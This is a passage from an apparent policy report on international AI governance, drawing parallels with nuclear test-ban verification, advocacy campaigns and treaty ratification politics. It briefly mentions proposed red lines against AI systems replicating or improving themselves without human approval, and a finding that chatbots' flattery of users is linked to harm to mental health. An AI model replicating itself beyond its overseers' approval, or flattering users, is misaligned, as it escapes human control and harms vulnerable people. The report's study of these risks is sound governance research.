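The constants A and B come from past tests of known size, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and weakens the waves, so the same explosion looks bigger almost anywhere else. Van der Vink and Paine cite an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, which the Nevada formula put at 300 kilotons. The bias correction is meant to remove this error. The US government had used too small a correction for Kazakhstan and so had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit. The new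 stations' recordings of American tests in Nevada gave scientists their first unclassified data on how much the waves weaken between the two sites. Cochran reported that the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

The other dispute was about hidden tests, because a country might muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. In September 1987 Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, chosen to produce about the same tremor as a muffled one-kiloton nuclear test. The stations picked up all three clearly. Physics Today's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data* (1987) reports that the scientists could easily tell the waves from one of the explosions apart from those of a distant earthquake, which had arrived about a minute earlier.

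Both governments hindered the work. The United States would not let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched an American test and a demonstration of the measuring method Washington preferred. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the NRDC switch off its instruments around each test, and at first the stations were off about half the time. To have the instruments switched off, the Soviet Union had to warn the NRDC, which gave outsiders official notice of Soviet tests for the first time. In June the two partners agreed on five stations farther away that could record the tests.

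The project's effect on policy is clearest in Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional staff member who had attended the Moscow workshop, helped prepare a measure to stop funding for one year for all but the smallest nuclear tests. The House of Representatives passed it on 8 August 1986, the first time it had voted for a binding halt. Congressional negotiators dropped the measure that autumn. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to new talks, with an end to all testing as the ultimate goal. The Reagan administration had said that a complete ban was not worth discussing while the country relied on nuclear weapons. Physics Today wrote only that the project "may have helped" with this change.

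The Soviet decision to admit foreign instruments was a major break with the past, but it came before the project. Velikhov had told the American physicist Frank von Hippel in October 1985 that a foreign group could set up seismometers near the test site, according to a later account co-written by Cochran. The stations were evidence of this new openness for Americans who would not have taken it on trust.

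von Hippel and colleagues continue the story to 1992, when Congress imposed a halt on testing and required talks on a complete ban, and to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. That treaty has still not entered into force, although every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has stopped testing, apart from some disputed American accusations against Russia and China. By 1992, however, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia and France had suspended their tests. Congress could well have acted without the stations.

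van der Vink and Paine go further and argue that verification was never the main obstacle. In their view, successive administrations wanted to keep testing new weapons and used doubts about monitoring as an excuse. (Paine had joined the NRDC by then, which makes this a notable admission.) If they are right, better science could not have changed the administration's mind. But it could take away the excuse, and that mattered to members of Congress who had believed it.

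A similar project for AI might have American and Chinese researchers test location checks or tamper-resistant meters on a small cluster of chips in each country. Governments would learn more from this than from another paper on feasibility. It would also be harder to arrange, because an AI monitor may have to be installed close to valuable secrets, whereas a seismometer reveals nothing about how a bomb works. Hatz describes a similar problem in nuclear safety cooperation, where research by Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex technology required more trust.

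### Unofficial talks on AI

The closest AI equivalent of Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Its conveners include the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Each produced a short public statement, so the dialogues are less discreet than most unofficial talks.

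Other unofficial talks are more private. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts twice in Geneva, and the meetings became public only when the Financial Times reported them in January 2024.

Wording from one of the public statements seems to have reached an official text. In March 2024 the scientists in Beijing proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, at the Seoul summit, ministers listed severe risks that included AI systems replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission". Officials could instead have taken the idea from researchers who test AI models, who were already using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation".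 The Seoul statement committed only one side of the dialogue, because China did not sign it.

The link between unofficial talks and official agreement is weaker for the 2024 US-China statement on nuclear weapons. Experts had discussed military AI in unofficial meetings for years beforehand, but both governments already favoured the policy. The meetings may still have helped by showing each side what the other would accept.

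Unofficial talks on AI are limited because many leading AI academics no longer work on the most advanced models, which companies build and largely keep secret. These academics can agree to a red line in good faith without knowing how close a company is to crossing it. Pugwash participants, by contrast, included people who had designed nuclear weapons and advised governments on them.

### Two scientific reports

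Governments have also asked scientists for assessments. At Bletchley in 2023 they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, with Bengio as chair and support from the British government. The UN's Scientific Panel came later and has a wider membership.

| | Dialogues on AI Safety | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text | October 2023 | May 2024 (interim) | July 2026 |
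| Who chooses participants | The conveners | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Subject | Extreme risks | Risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits, risks and access |
| Recommends policy | Yes | No | No |

About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, and around 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated people to its advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report has probably influenced officials' discussions more than the agreements they sign. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at their July 2026 meeting attributed some of the agreement on risks across international forums to this report and the UN panel's report. Both reports found gaps in how developers measure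 and reduce risks before release.

The two assessments' agreement is not fully independent confirmation, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. But the panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and would be hard for one person to steer.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel is meant to give governments a common set of facts, so it is a poor start that the United States, which has the largest share of the world's AI computing power, rejected it before it had published anything.

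The panel's first report covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. It documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. It also argued that countries differ both in their access to AI products and in their capacity to influence how AI develops, which takes skilled people and computing infrastructure. Some participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe credited the report with moving the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building and into safety.

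An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly. By November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the doubling time for such tasks at about 3.6 months. Between its reports, the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance measures work.

The co-chairs' refusal to recommend policies fits the General Assembly's instruction to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. It protects the panel from the charge of taking sides between Washington and Beijing. But it also means the panel lacks a shared policy aim, one of the features in Haas's definition. The ozone scientists discussed in his volume helped identify specific policies. Someone else will have to draw policies from the panel's findings, and it may well be a company or a campaign.

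The panel's independence is also in dispute. In July 2026 Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that the panel's report did not establish that independence. Dignum had served on the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, so she was not hostile to a UN role. Members of the panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. These rules deal with obvious conflicts, but they do less about the fact that much of the evidence on advanced models comes from the companies that build them.

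### Who pays for AI governance research

No reliable total exists for spending on AI governance research, because funders classify their grants differently and some do not publish them. Governments pay for official institutes and some university research, and companies pay for their own research. The largest private donor for most of the past decade has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

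Some of its grants have been large enough to create institutions. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and national security. In early 2025 it offered about $40 million in a single call for proposals on technical AI safety. Adjusted for inflation, the American Pugwash group's target for 1963 would be about 1% of that sum.

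In October 2025 ten other foundations, led by the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years through a coalition called Humanity AI. Its subjects include work, education, democracy and culture as well as security, so only a fraction of the money is likely to go to research that would help negotiate a treaty.

MacArthur's history shows the risk of relying on a few donors. It helped pay for the seismic stations in 1986 and became the largest private funder of nuclear policy, supplying roughly a third of the charitable money in the field. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final round of grants. Other donors did not make up the difference, and research groups had to cut staff or look for money elsewhere. Russia invaded Ukraine the following year, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads has now expired. Training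 experts who could help negotiate a new one takes many years, much longer than a foundation needs to change its strategy.

AI governance could suffer in the same way if its main donor lost interest or money. This happened on a small scale in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its owners' foundation could not pay grants it had promised.

### Whether donors set the agenda

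Critics say that a few rich donors have decided which AI risks governments worry about. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding a Horizon Institute for Public Service programme that placed AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The critics it quoted thought this network of fellows drew attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative catastrophes. They also worried that strict licensing would favour the leading AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in one of them, Anthropic.

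Horizon replied that it does not tell fellows what positions to take. Defenders of the funding add that donors supported this research when governments showed little interest, and that without it officials would depend even more on companies for advice. Many researchers also held their views before anyone paid them, which is a good reason to doubt that donors buy conclusions. It does less to address the worry that donors choose among researchers, because a donor can change the balance of a debate by funding only people who already agree with it.

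The nuclear cases suggest that donors can influence a project indirectly, through what its planners expect them to fund. The NRDC signed its agreement in Moscow before it raised the money, so the foundations did not think of the project. But Cochran said in his 2026 interview that he first planned to put stations only around the Nevada site, to detect secret American tests. He realised that no one would fund a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union, and a colleague suggested monitoring both countries, which was a much better plan.

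Eaton, by contrast, left the scientists' agenda alone but still damaged their reputation. Chinese officials may be similarly suspicious of a dialogue funded by wealthy Americans in the technology industry, whatever its participants discuss. Raising money from several countries and publishing the grants would help reduce that suspicion. Pugwash's national groups each paid for their own scientists' travel, which spread the cost but kept out people from poorer and more distant countries.

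## Advocacy campaigns and their donors

Some donors who fund research on treaties also pay campaigners to press governments to sign them. The campaigns against landmines and nuclear weapons each won a treaty and a Nobel Peace Prize, and newer campaigns on autonomous weapons and advanced AI have borrowed many of their methods. It is fairly easy to find out how these campaigns spent their money, but much harder to know whether governments would have acted differently without them.

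### What the money buys

A campaign can change a treaty's wording only through the people who negotiate it. Small countries are often the easiest to help, because a single diplomat in Geneva may cover several treaties with no specialist at home to call. A campaigner who can explain a draft clause by the next morning is useful to that diplomat. Campaigners also supply text. In 2013 Article 36, a British nonprofit, began arguing that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control". Dozens of governments took up the phrase, and the elements that the CCW's expert group agreed in September 2026 express a similar idea. Scher and colleagues drafted a whole treaty on superintelligence, but no negotiation yet exists in which a delegate could propose it.

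Advocacy campaigns pay for campaigners to travel to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots paid for nine campaigners from eight countries to attend the autonomous weapons talks in August 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, and for 19 to attend a UN meeting in New York the following May. A Nigerian campaigner can probably get a meeting with the Nigerian delegation more easily than a campaigner from another country can. How much influence campaigners gain by attending depends on the access rules, which were generous at the landmine negotiations in Oslo and restrictive in Strasbourg.

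Polls, petitions and meetings with legislators can make a government more willing to negotiate or ratify an agreement, but they rarely determine what wording it will accept. In 2016, after the peace group PAX and its partners gathered more than 40,000 signatures, the Dutch parliament pressed its government to join the talks on a nuclear ban treaty. The Netherlands became the only NATO member to take part, and then cast the only vote against the text.

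Campaigns that organise friendly governments can affect both the wording of an agreement and the political will behind it. In April 2024, Stop Killer Robots worked with Austria to bring governments to a conference in Vienna, which 144 states attended. That month it also supported a meeting in Sierra Leone where West African governments called for a binding treaty with prohibitions and regulations. The meeting gave those governments' delegations a shared position to defend in Geneva, although it could not itself change the draft there.

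### Stop Killer Robots' accounts

The Stop Killer Robots coalition had 301 member organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, up from 274 in 71 countries that March. Nine of them, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, PAX and Article 36, form its steering committee. Another member, Mines Action Canada, used to manage the coalition's money. The coalition's own Swiss association started work only in August 2025, so the accounts in the coalition's *Annual Report 2025* cover five months.

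In that time the association took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs, of which 721,000 came from donations and 478,000 from grants. It spent about 481,000:

| Spending, August–December 2025 | Swiss francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Media and communications | 111,000 | 23% |
| Staff | 106,000 | 22% |
| Support for national programmes | 68,000 | 14% |
| International action and meetings | 63,000 | 13% |
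| Research and monitoring | 53,000 | 11% |
| Financial and other operating costs | 81,000 | 17% |

The association ended the year with a surplus of 735,000 francs, or 61% of its income. This doesn't necessarily mean it had more money than it could use, since a new body may receive a large grant all at once and the decisive conference was still a year away. But with a surplus this large, scaling up the figures for these five months would not give a normal annual budget.

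The coalition also passes money on to its members. In the year to March 2025, it gave them $232,280 in small grants for national projects in 26 countries and a few regional and thematic ones. Even if all of it had gone to the national projects, the average would have been less than $9,000 per country. That can pay for a local campaigner to hold an event or collect legislators' signatures, but it seems very unlikely to change a defence ministry's position.

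Most of the coalition's income in both periods came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. The foundation hosts funds for others, so its name does not identify the original donors. United Peace International, a private Japanese donor, paid for some outreach in the earlier period. Neither annual report names a government donor.

Support in UN General Assembly votes has stayed at around 165 states since 2024, although the coalition cites the votes as evidence of momentum. Nearly every government willing to vote yes was already doing so. A better measure is the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft text, which rose by more than half in the year to September 2026. Stop Killer Robots was urging governments to take this position, but so was Brazil, which organised the original joint statement, and the draft itself had improved.

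The coalition's work with legislators is more obviously limited, because none of the signatures it reported for its parliamentary pledge in these periods came from the United States, Russia, Israel or China. It reported 132 signatures from 17 countries in the year to March 2025, and 41 from eight countries in 2025. The campaign has enlarged an existing majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so governments it had not persuaded could still block an agreement.

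### Funders that also campaign

Swiss Philanthropy Foundation's Peace Fund supports three organisations: Stop Killer Robots, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and the Lex International Fund. Donors can choose how to divide a gift among the three, according to the foundation's donor brochure, *Protecting Peace Preserving Humanity* (2025). The foundation as a whole distributes about 40 million francs a year to some 500 nonprofits, but the brochure does not break this total down by grantee.

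Lex is both a funder and a campaigner. *Beatrice Fihn*, a profile by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a philanthropic fund for developing international law. The Swiss foundation calls it a "strategic communications initiative". Fihn, its director, led ICAN when it won the Nobel prize in 2017 and is a senior fellow at UNIDIR. The overlap helps campaigners pass on what they have learned. It also means that several apparently separate advocates of a weapons treaty share donors and former colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

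The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded in 2014, has far more money. In 2021 the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million. It makes grants, some of them small. In 2024, for example, it offered $15,000 each for papers proposing designs for global institutions to govern AI. It also campaigns in its own name. Its 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, about swarms of tiny drones that hunt people using facial recognition, was aimed at the Geneva talks and reached a wide audience.

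Despite their money and fame, neither organisation got what it wanted from the autonomous weapons conference in November 2026. Fihn complained that governments were only "pushing the can down the road", ABC News reported. Tegmark said states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

### What the nuclear ban treaty changed

ICAN got a treaty by giving up on a consensus that included the nuclear powers. The campaign, which began in 2007 and now has more than 700 partner organisations, argued that governments should treat nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, as they had treated landmines. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and Austria then collected governments' pledges to close the gap in international law on nuclear weapons. The General Assembly voted in December 2016 to start negotiations,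 although the United States had urged its NATO allies to vote against them. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining.

ICAN had less control over the text. It wanted an explicit ban on financing nuclear weapons, but the negotiators left this out. They did prohibit developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use the weapons, which was most of what the campaign had asked for. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

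The treaty now has 75 parties, and 26 more states have signed it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed or joined it. Nearly all the parties had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the new treaty requires little change from most of them.

More than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain, down from about 15,000 in 2017, and the president of the General Assembly expects the number to grow. The decline came mainly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, not from the treaty. Meanwhile, several nuclear-armed states modernised or enlarged the arsenals they meant to keep.

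The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. In a joint declaration, the parties attacked the "fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join, according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The parties can help victims without the nuclear powers, and this may be the treaty's most tangible effect.

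ICAN's supporters say they expect the treaty to work slowly, by making nuclear weapons so shameful that banks stop financing them and allies of nuclear-armed states stop hosting them. There are some signs of this. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided in 2018 to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. But no weapons programme has stopped for lack of money, and stigma can weaken when governments feel threatened. Landmines carried a much stronger stigma, yet the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, and five European countries near Russia have since left the treaty that bans them.

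A treaty's adoption is a poor measure of success for a campaign's donors. ICAN worked on a modest scale and with great skill, and it did what it set out to do, but the states with nuclear weapons have carried on much as before.

### Campaigns to limit advanced AI

Two public appeals in the autumn of 2025 asked governments for international limits on AI. Maria Ressa, now a co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced the first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the UN in September as world leaders gathered there. In it, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never allow, with strong enforcement. Governments have made no such agreement, and the deadline is less than a month away.

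The Future of Life Institute organised the second appeal, in October. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The institute also polled 2,000 American adults, and 64% wanted either no superhuman AI at all or none until it was proven safe and controllable.

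In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The appeals may have helped, but by then several heads of AI companies were also asking Congress for rules, and employees of those companies endorsed the bill. The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

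The bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. A legislature or treaty conference has to agree on a definition of what it is banning, even though hundreds of signatories can support a ban without doing so.

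ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, puts most of its effort into persuading legislators. Its staff ask for a meeting, explain why they think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and then ask the legislator to support a public statement. They count each step, as a sales team would. They campaign only on extinction. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, write that they would consider time spent on autonomous weapons or job losses a failure. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, widened its work in 2025 to include AI systems that help soldiers choose targets.

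ControlAI has reached an impressive number of lawmakers for a team of fewer than 15 people. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, and about half of those it met in Britain then supported its campaign, according to *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Its one employee in Canada had briefed more than 135 members of parliament by November, nearly a third of the total, and over 40 parliamentarians publicly supported its statement, according to *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). In the United States, where lawmakers' time is harder to get, ControlAI counts more than 100 briefings of members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. When Miotti and colleagues wrote, it had met 18 members.

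About 30,000 people used ControlAI's website to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages, or around seven each. The number of messages a legislator receives may therefore overstate the number of worried voters.

Official action has followed, but none of it limits AI. ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. He used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and bills introduced this way seldom pass. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The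 government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

More than 110 British lawmakers supported ControlAI's earlier statement, which called only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. About 70 supported an outright ban. The drop is unsurprising, but it suggests that signing the milder statement is a poor guide to whether a lawmaker supports the ban ControlAI wants.

### The $50 million plan

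Miotti and colleagues estimate that $50 million a year would give ControlAI about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban in the next few years, and that $500 million would raise this to about 30%. The smaller budget would pay for around 18 people to brief Congress, $16 million of advertising in the United States and elsewhere, and teams in every G7 country. Miotti and colleagues chose the G7, which does not include China, because it contains the most powerful countries that they are confident respond to democratic pressure.

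*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* describes its odds as coming "mostly by gut feeling". A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the article gives no reason to say 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. The objection is sound, as the plan's own list of hurdles shows. Six things must all go right, from keeping a healthy organisation as it grows to persuading the United States and China to take part, or else building a coalition strong enough to deter them. If the six were independent, each would need about a 68% chance for the combined chance to reach 10%. At 50% each, the combined chance would be 1.6%.

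A more basic disagreement is about why governments have not acted. Miotti and colleagues think the main obstacle is that politicians have never heard the danger explained plainly, and that hardly anyone who understood it would choose to risk extinction. If so, the campaign would cost much less than one on abortion or drugs, where the two sides want opposite things. But the British government hosted the Bletchley summit and signed a declaration about catastrophic harm from AI, and it still rejected Sobel's bill. Many officials have heard the argument and think the danger is smaller, or further off, than the danger of falling behind, so another briefing may not change their minds.

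### Testing whether a campaign mattered

ControlAI could test part of its work quite easily by choosing at random which lawmakers to invite to meetings. Those who agree to meet are probably more sympathetic than those who refuse, so a success rate of one in two exaggerates the effect of the meetings. Suppose a campaign invites a random 200 of 400 lawmakers it has never contacted. If 100 accept and 50 of them sign, the campaign has won over half of those it met but only 25% of those it invited. The fair comparison is between everyone it invited and everyone it did not. If 5% of the uninvited group signed anyway, the invitations raised support by 20 percentage points.

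Political scientists have run experiments like this in American state legislatures, with mixed results. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent a random half of the state's representatives the results of a poll of their own constituents on a spending bill. Those who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Daniel Bergan found that emails from supporters of a smoking ban won votes for it in New Hampshire. But four later experiments, in which lobbyists contacted randomly chosen legislators in two states, found no effect on what the legislators did. State bills are also very different from a treaty on which a country's military position may depend.

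Nobody can randomise treaty negotiations, so evidence of a campaign's influence has to come from documents and timing. An investigator can compare dated drafts to find out who first proposed a phrase. If a delegate read out a campaign's sentence word for word, and no earlier government paper contained it, the campaign very likely changed the wording. Its effect on the government's willingness to negotiate is harder to show. An investigator can compare countries where the campaign worked hard with similar ones it neglected, but this may overstate the campaign's effect, because campaigns tend to spend money where they already expect to win.

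Donors could help by asking a campaign to write down beforehand which governments it expects to persuade, by when, and what would count as failure. Most campaigns choose goals they can hardly miss, such as "momentum". The red lines call set a date, so observers will soon be able to say that it missed its target.

### Unelected influence, a few donors and absent powers

Campaigns and their donors are unelected, and a small delegation that relies on a campaign for advice may take positions its own voters have never heard of. Campaigners reply that governments remain free to ignore them, and that large states and companies bring their own experts, so helping small delegations makes negotiations fairer. This seems right for briefings but is less persuasive for money that passes through a hosted fund, because outsiders cannot judge an adviser's interests without knowing who pays. Publishing the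 names of large donors would solve most of the problem.

Relying on a few donors is also risky for the campaigns. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Its executive director, Green-Lowe, wrote in an appeal for money that its traditional donors had declined to continue and that it would have to close within 30 days. He warned that closing would damage relationships in Congress that later advocates would need. ControlAI has 180,000 email subscribers but asks only for individual gifts of $100,000 or more, because it isn't set up to handle smaller ones. Stop Killer Robots has made finding more donors a priority and began raising money online in late 2025. Small donations would make both groups less vulnerable, but the most frightening messages might then raise the most money.

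The objection that bans without the major powers achieve little is more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons. A treaty among states that were never going to train the most advanced models would restrain almost nobody. Supporters can point out that some middle powers, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, supply essential parts of the chip industry. These three could contribute a lot to the coalition that Miotti and colleagues hope for, one strong enough to deter countries that stay outside. But all three depend on the United States for their defence and have joined its Pax Silica group, so a campaign would have to persuade them to use their position in the chip industry against their main ally.

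## Company lobbying and national approval

The companies that an AI treaty would regulate can spend far more than the campaigns for one. They can influence the result without a seat at the negotiations. A government that has agreed to a text usually needs approval at home before it can join, which gives companies a second chance to change or stop the agreement.

Some companies lobby to block a treaty altogether. Others accept one but try to narrow it, for instance by exempting their own products. A large company may also ask for strict rules, because it fears the danger or because smaller rivals would struggle to comply. Spending figures alone don't show which of these aims a company has.

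### Putnam's two-level game

Robert Strauss, an American trade negotiator in the 1970s, said he spent as much time negotiating with industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) quotes him and describes this kind of bargaining as a two-level game. At one level, negotiators from different countries reach a tentative deal. At the other, people in each country decide whether to accept it. They can approve or reject the deal but not rewrite it, since any change would need the other side's agreement. Approval may mean a vote in parliament, but Putnam also includes the consent of anyone else whose cooperation the deal needs, such as a ministry or a trade union.

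Putnam calls the set of deals a country would approve its win-set. An agreement is possible only if the win-sets overlap. Suppose two countries are negotiating an AI treaty, and each possible text has a strictness score from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict). Country A's legislature will accept anything up to 4. Country B's legislature will accept only 3 or higher, because it thinks a weak treaty is worse than none.

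| A's upper limit | B's lower limit | Texts both would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (before lobbying) | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| 3.5 (after some lobbying) | 3 | 3 to 3.5 |
| 2 (after more lobbying) | 3 | None |

If companies in country A persuade its legislature to lower its limit to 2, no deal is possible, even though both negotiators still want one. If the limit falls only to 3.5, a weaker treaty is still possible. Negotiators who split the difference would have agreed on 3.5 before the lobbying and would agree on 3.25 after it. If A's limit had started at 8, lowering it by two points would still have left every text from 3 to 6 available. Lobbying is therefore most likely to block a treaty that was only just acceptable before it.

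Country B could respond by accepting a text at 2 or by offering A a side payment to raise A's limit back to 3. Real treaties also have many clauses rather than one score, so negotiators can sometimes win over an opponent by changing a clause that nobody else cares much about.

A government can gain leverage in negotiations if few possible agreements would win approval at home (a small "win-set"). During the Panama Canal negotiations in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The Senate approved it in 1978 with 68 votes, one more than required. American negotiators in Strasbourg used a similar argument when they said they could not sign an AI treaty that imposed duties on private companies. Other governments often can't tell when a government is exaggerating its difficulties at home.

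Putnam also distinguishes governments that break a promise because it suits them from those that sincerely make a promise but can't get it approved. He calls the second case involuntary defection. Inspections and penalties do little to prevent it, because the government never joins the treaty.

Domestic politics can also help an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding and used that pressure to win the argument at home. Officials or companies that want AI rules could use a treaty in the same way.

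### How the United States approves agreements

In American law, the word "treaty" covers only agreements that the president sends to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. If all 100 vote, 34 can stop a treaty. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people fell five votes short, with 61 senators in favor and 38 against.

The alternative is an executive agreement, which can be just as binding under international law. Congress can approve one by simple majorities in both houses, as it did for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020. A president can also join some agreements without a new vote by relying on powers in the Constitution or existing laws, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement in 2016.

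Executive agreements are politically easier for the next president to abandon, but presidents have also left treaties that the Senate approved, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The approval route therefore probably affects whether the United States joins an agreement more than how long it stays. A president could perhaps set up an incident channel with China without asking Congress, but limits on how companies train AI models would almost certainly need a new law.

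An AI treaty would still need Republican votes in the Senate after the midterm elections of November 2026. The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But even if all 56 supported a treaty, they would need 11 Republicans to reach the required two-thirds majority, and the president would have to submit the treaty first.

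*The Ratification Premium*, a study of arms control, argues that presidents who favour such agreements can get around domestic constraints by making deals with other elites. To win Republican support for the New START treaty in 2010, Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. The Senate then approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Opponents of an AI treaty might similarly ask for more military AI spending, which could defeat some of the treaty's purpose.

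### The campaign against Kyoto

The Global Climate Coalition ran the best-known corporate campaign against a treaty. Oil companies, carmakers, electricity companies and trade associations formed the coalition in 1989. It argued that climate science was uncertain and that limits on emissions would damage the American economy.

In July 1997, five months before governments met in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy, or that limited industrialised countries' emissions without setting commitments for developing countries over the same period. The resolution was not legally binding, but negotiators could tell from it roughly which treaties the Senate would reject. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it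 to the Senate for approval.

Companies probably hardened senators' opposition to the treaty, but the 95–0 vote suggests that many would have opposed it anyway. The coalition lobbied for the position the senators took, but so did American trade unions, and Byrd represented West Virginia, a coal state with many jobs at risk. The coalition and its allies paid for much of a $13 million advertising campaign against the treaty, but the campaign began in September, after the vote.

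The evidence from 2001, when President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto, is more direct. In notes for a meeting with the coalition that June, State Department officials wrote that its advice had contributed to his decision. Officials have a reason to flatter a lobby they are about to meet, so the notes are not proof either. By then several large members, including BP, Shell and Ford, had left the coalition.

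### Estimating the effect of lobbying on a climate bill

The Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009 allows a more precise estimate. It would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House of Representatives but failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

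Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, first had to work out which companies expected to gain. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* describes their method. During 2009 and 2010, traders could bet on whether the United States would adopt the bill, and the price of the bet gave a running estimate of the bill's chances. Investors evidently expected a company to gain from the bill if its shares tended to rise when those chances improved, and to lose if its shares tended to fall.

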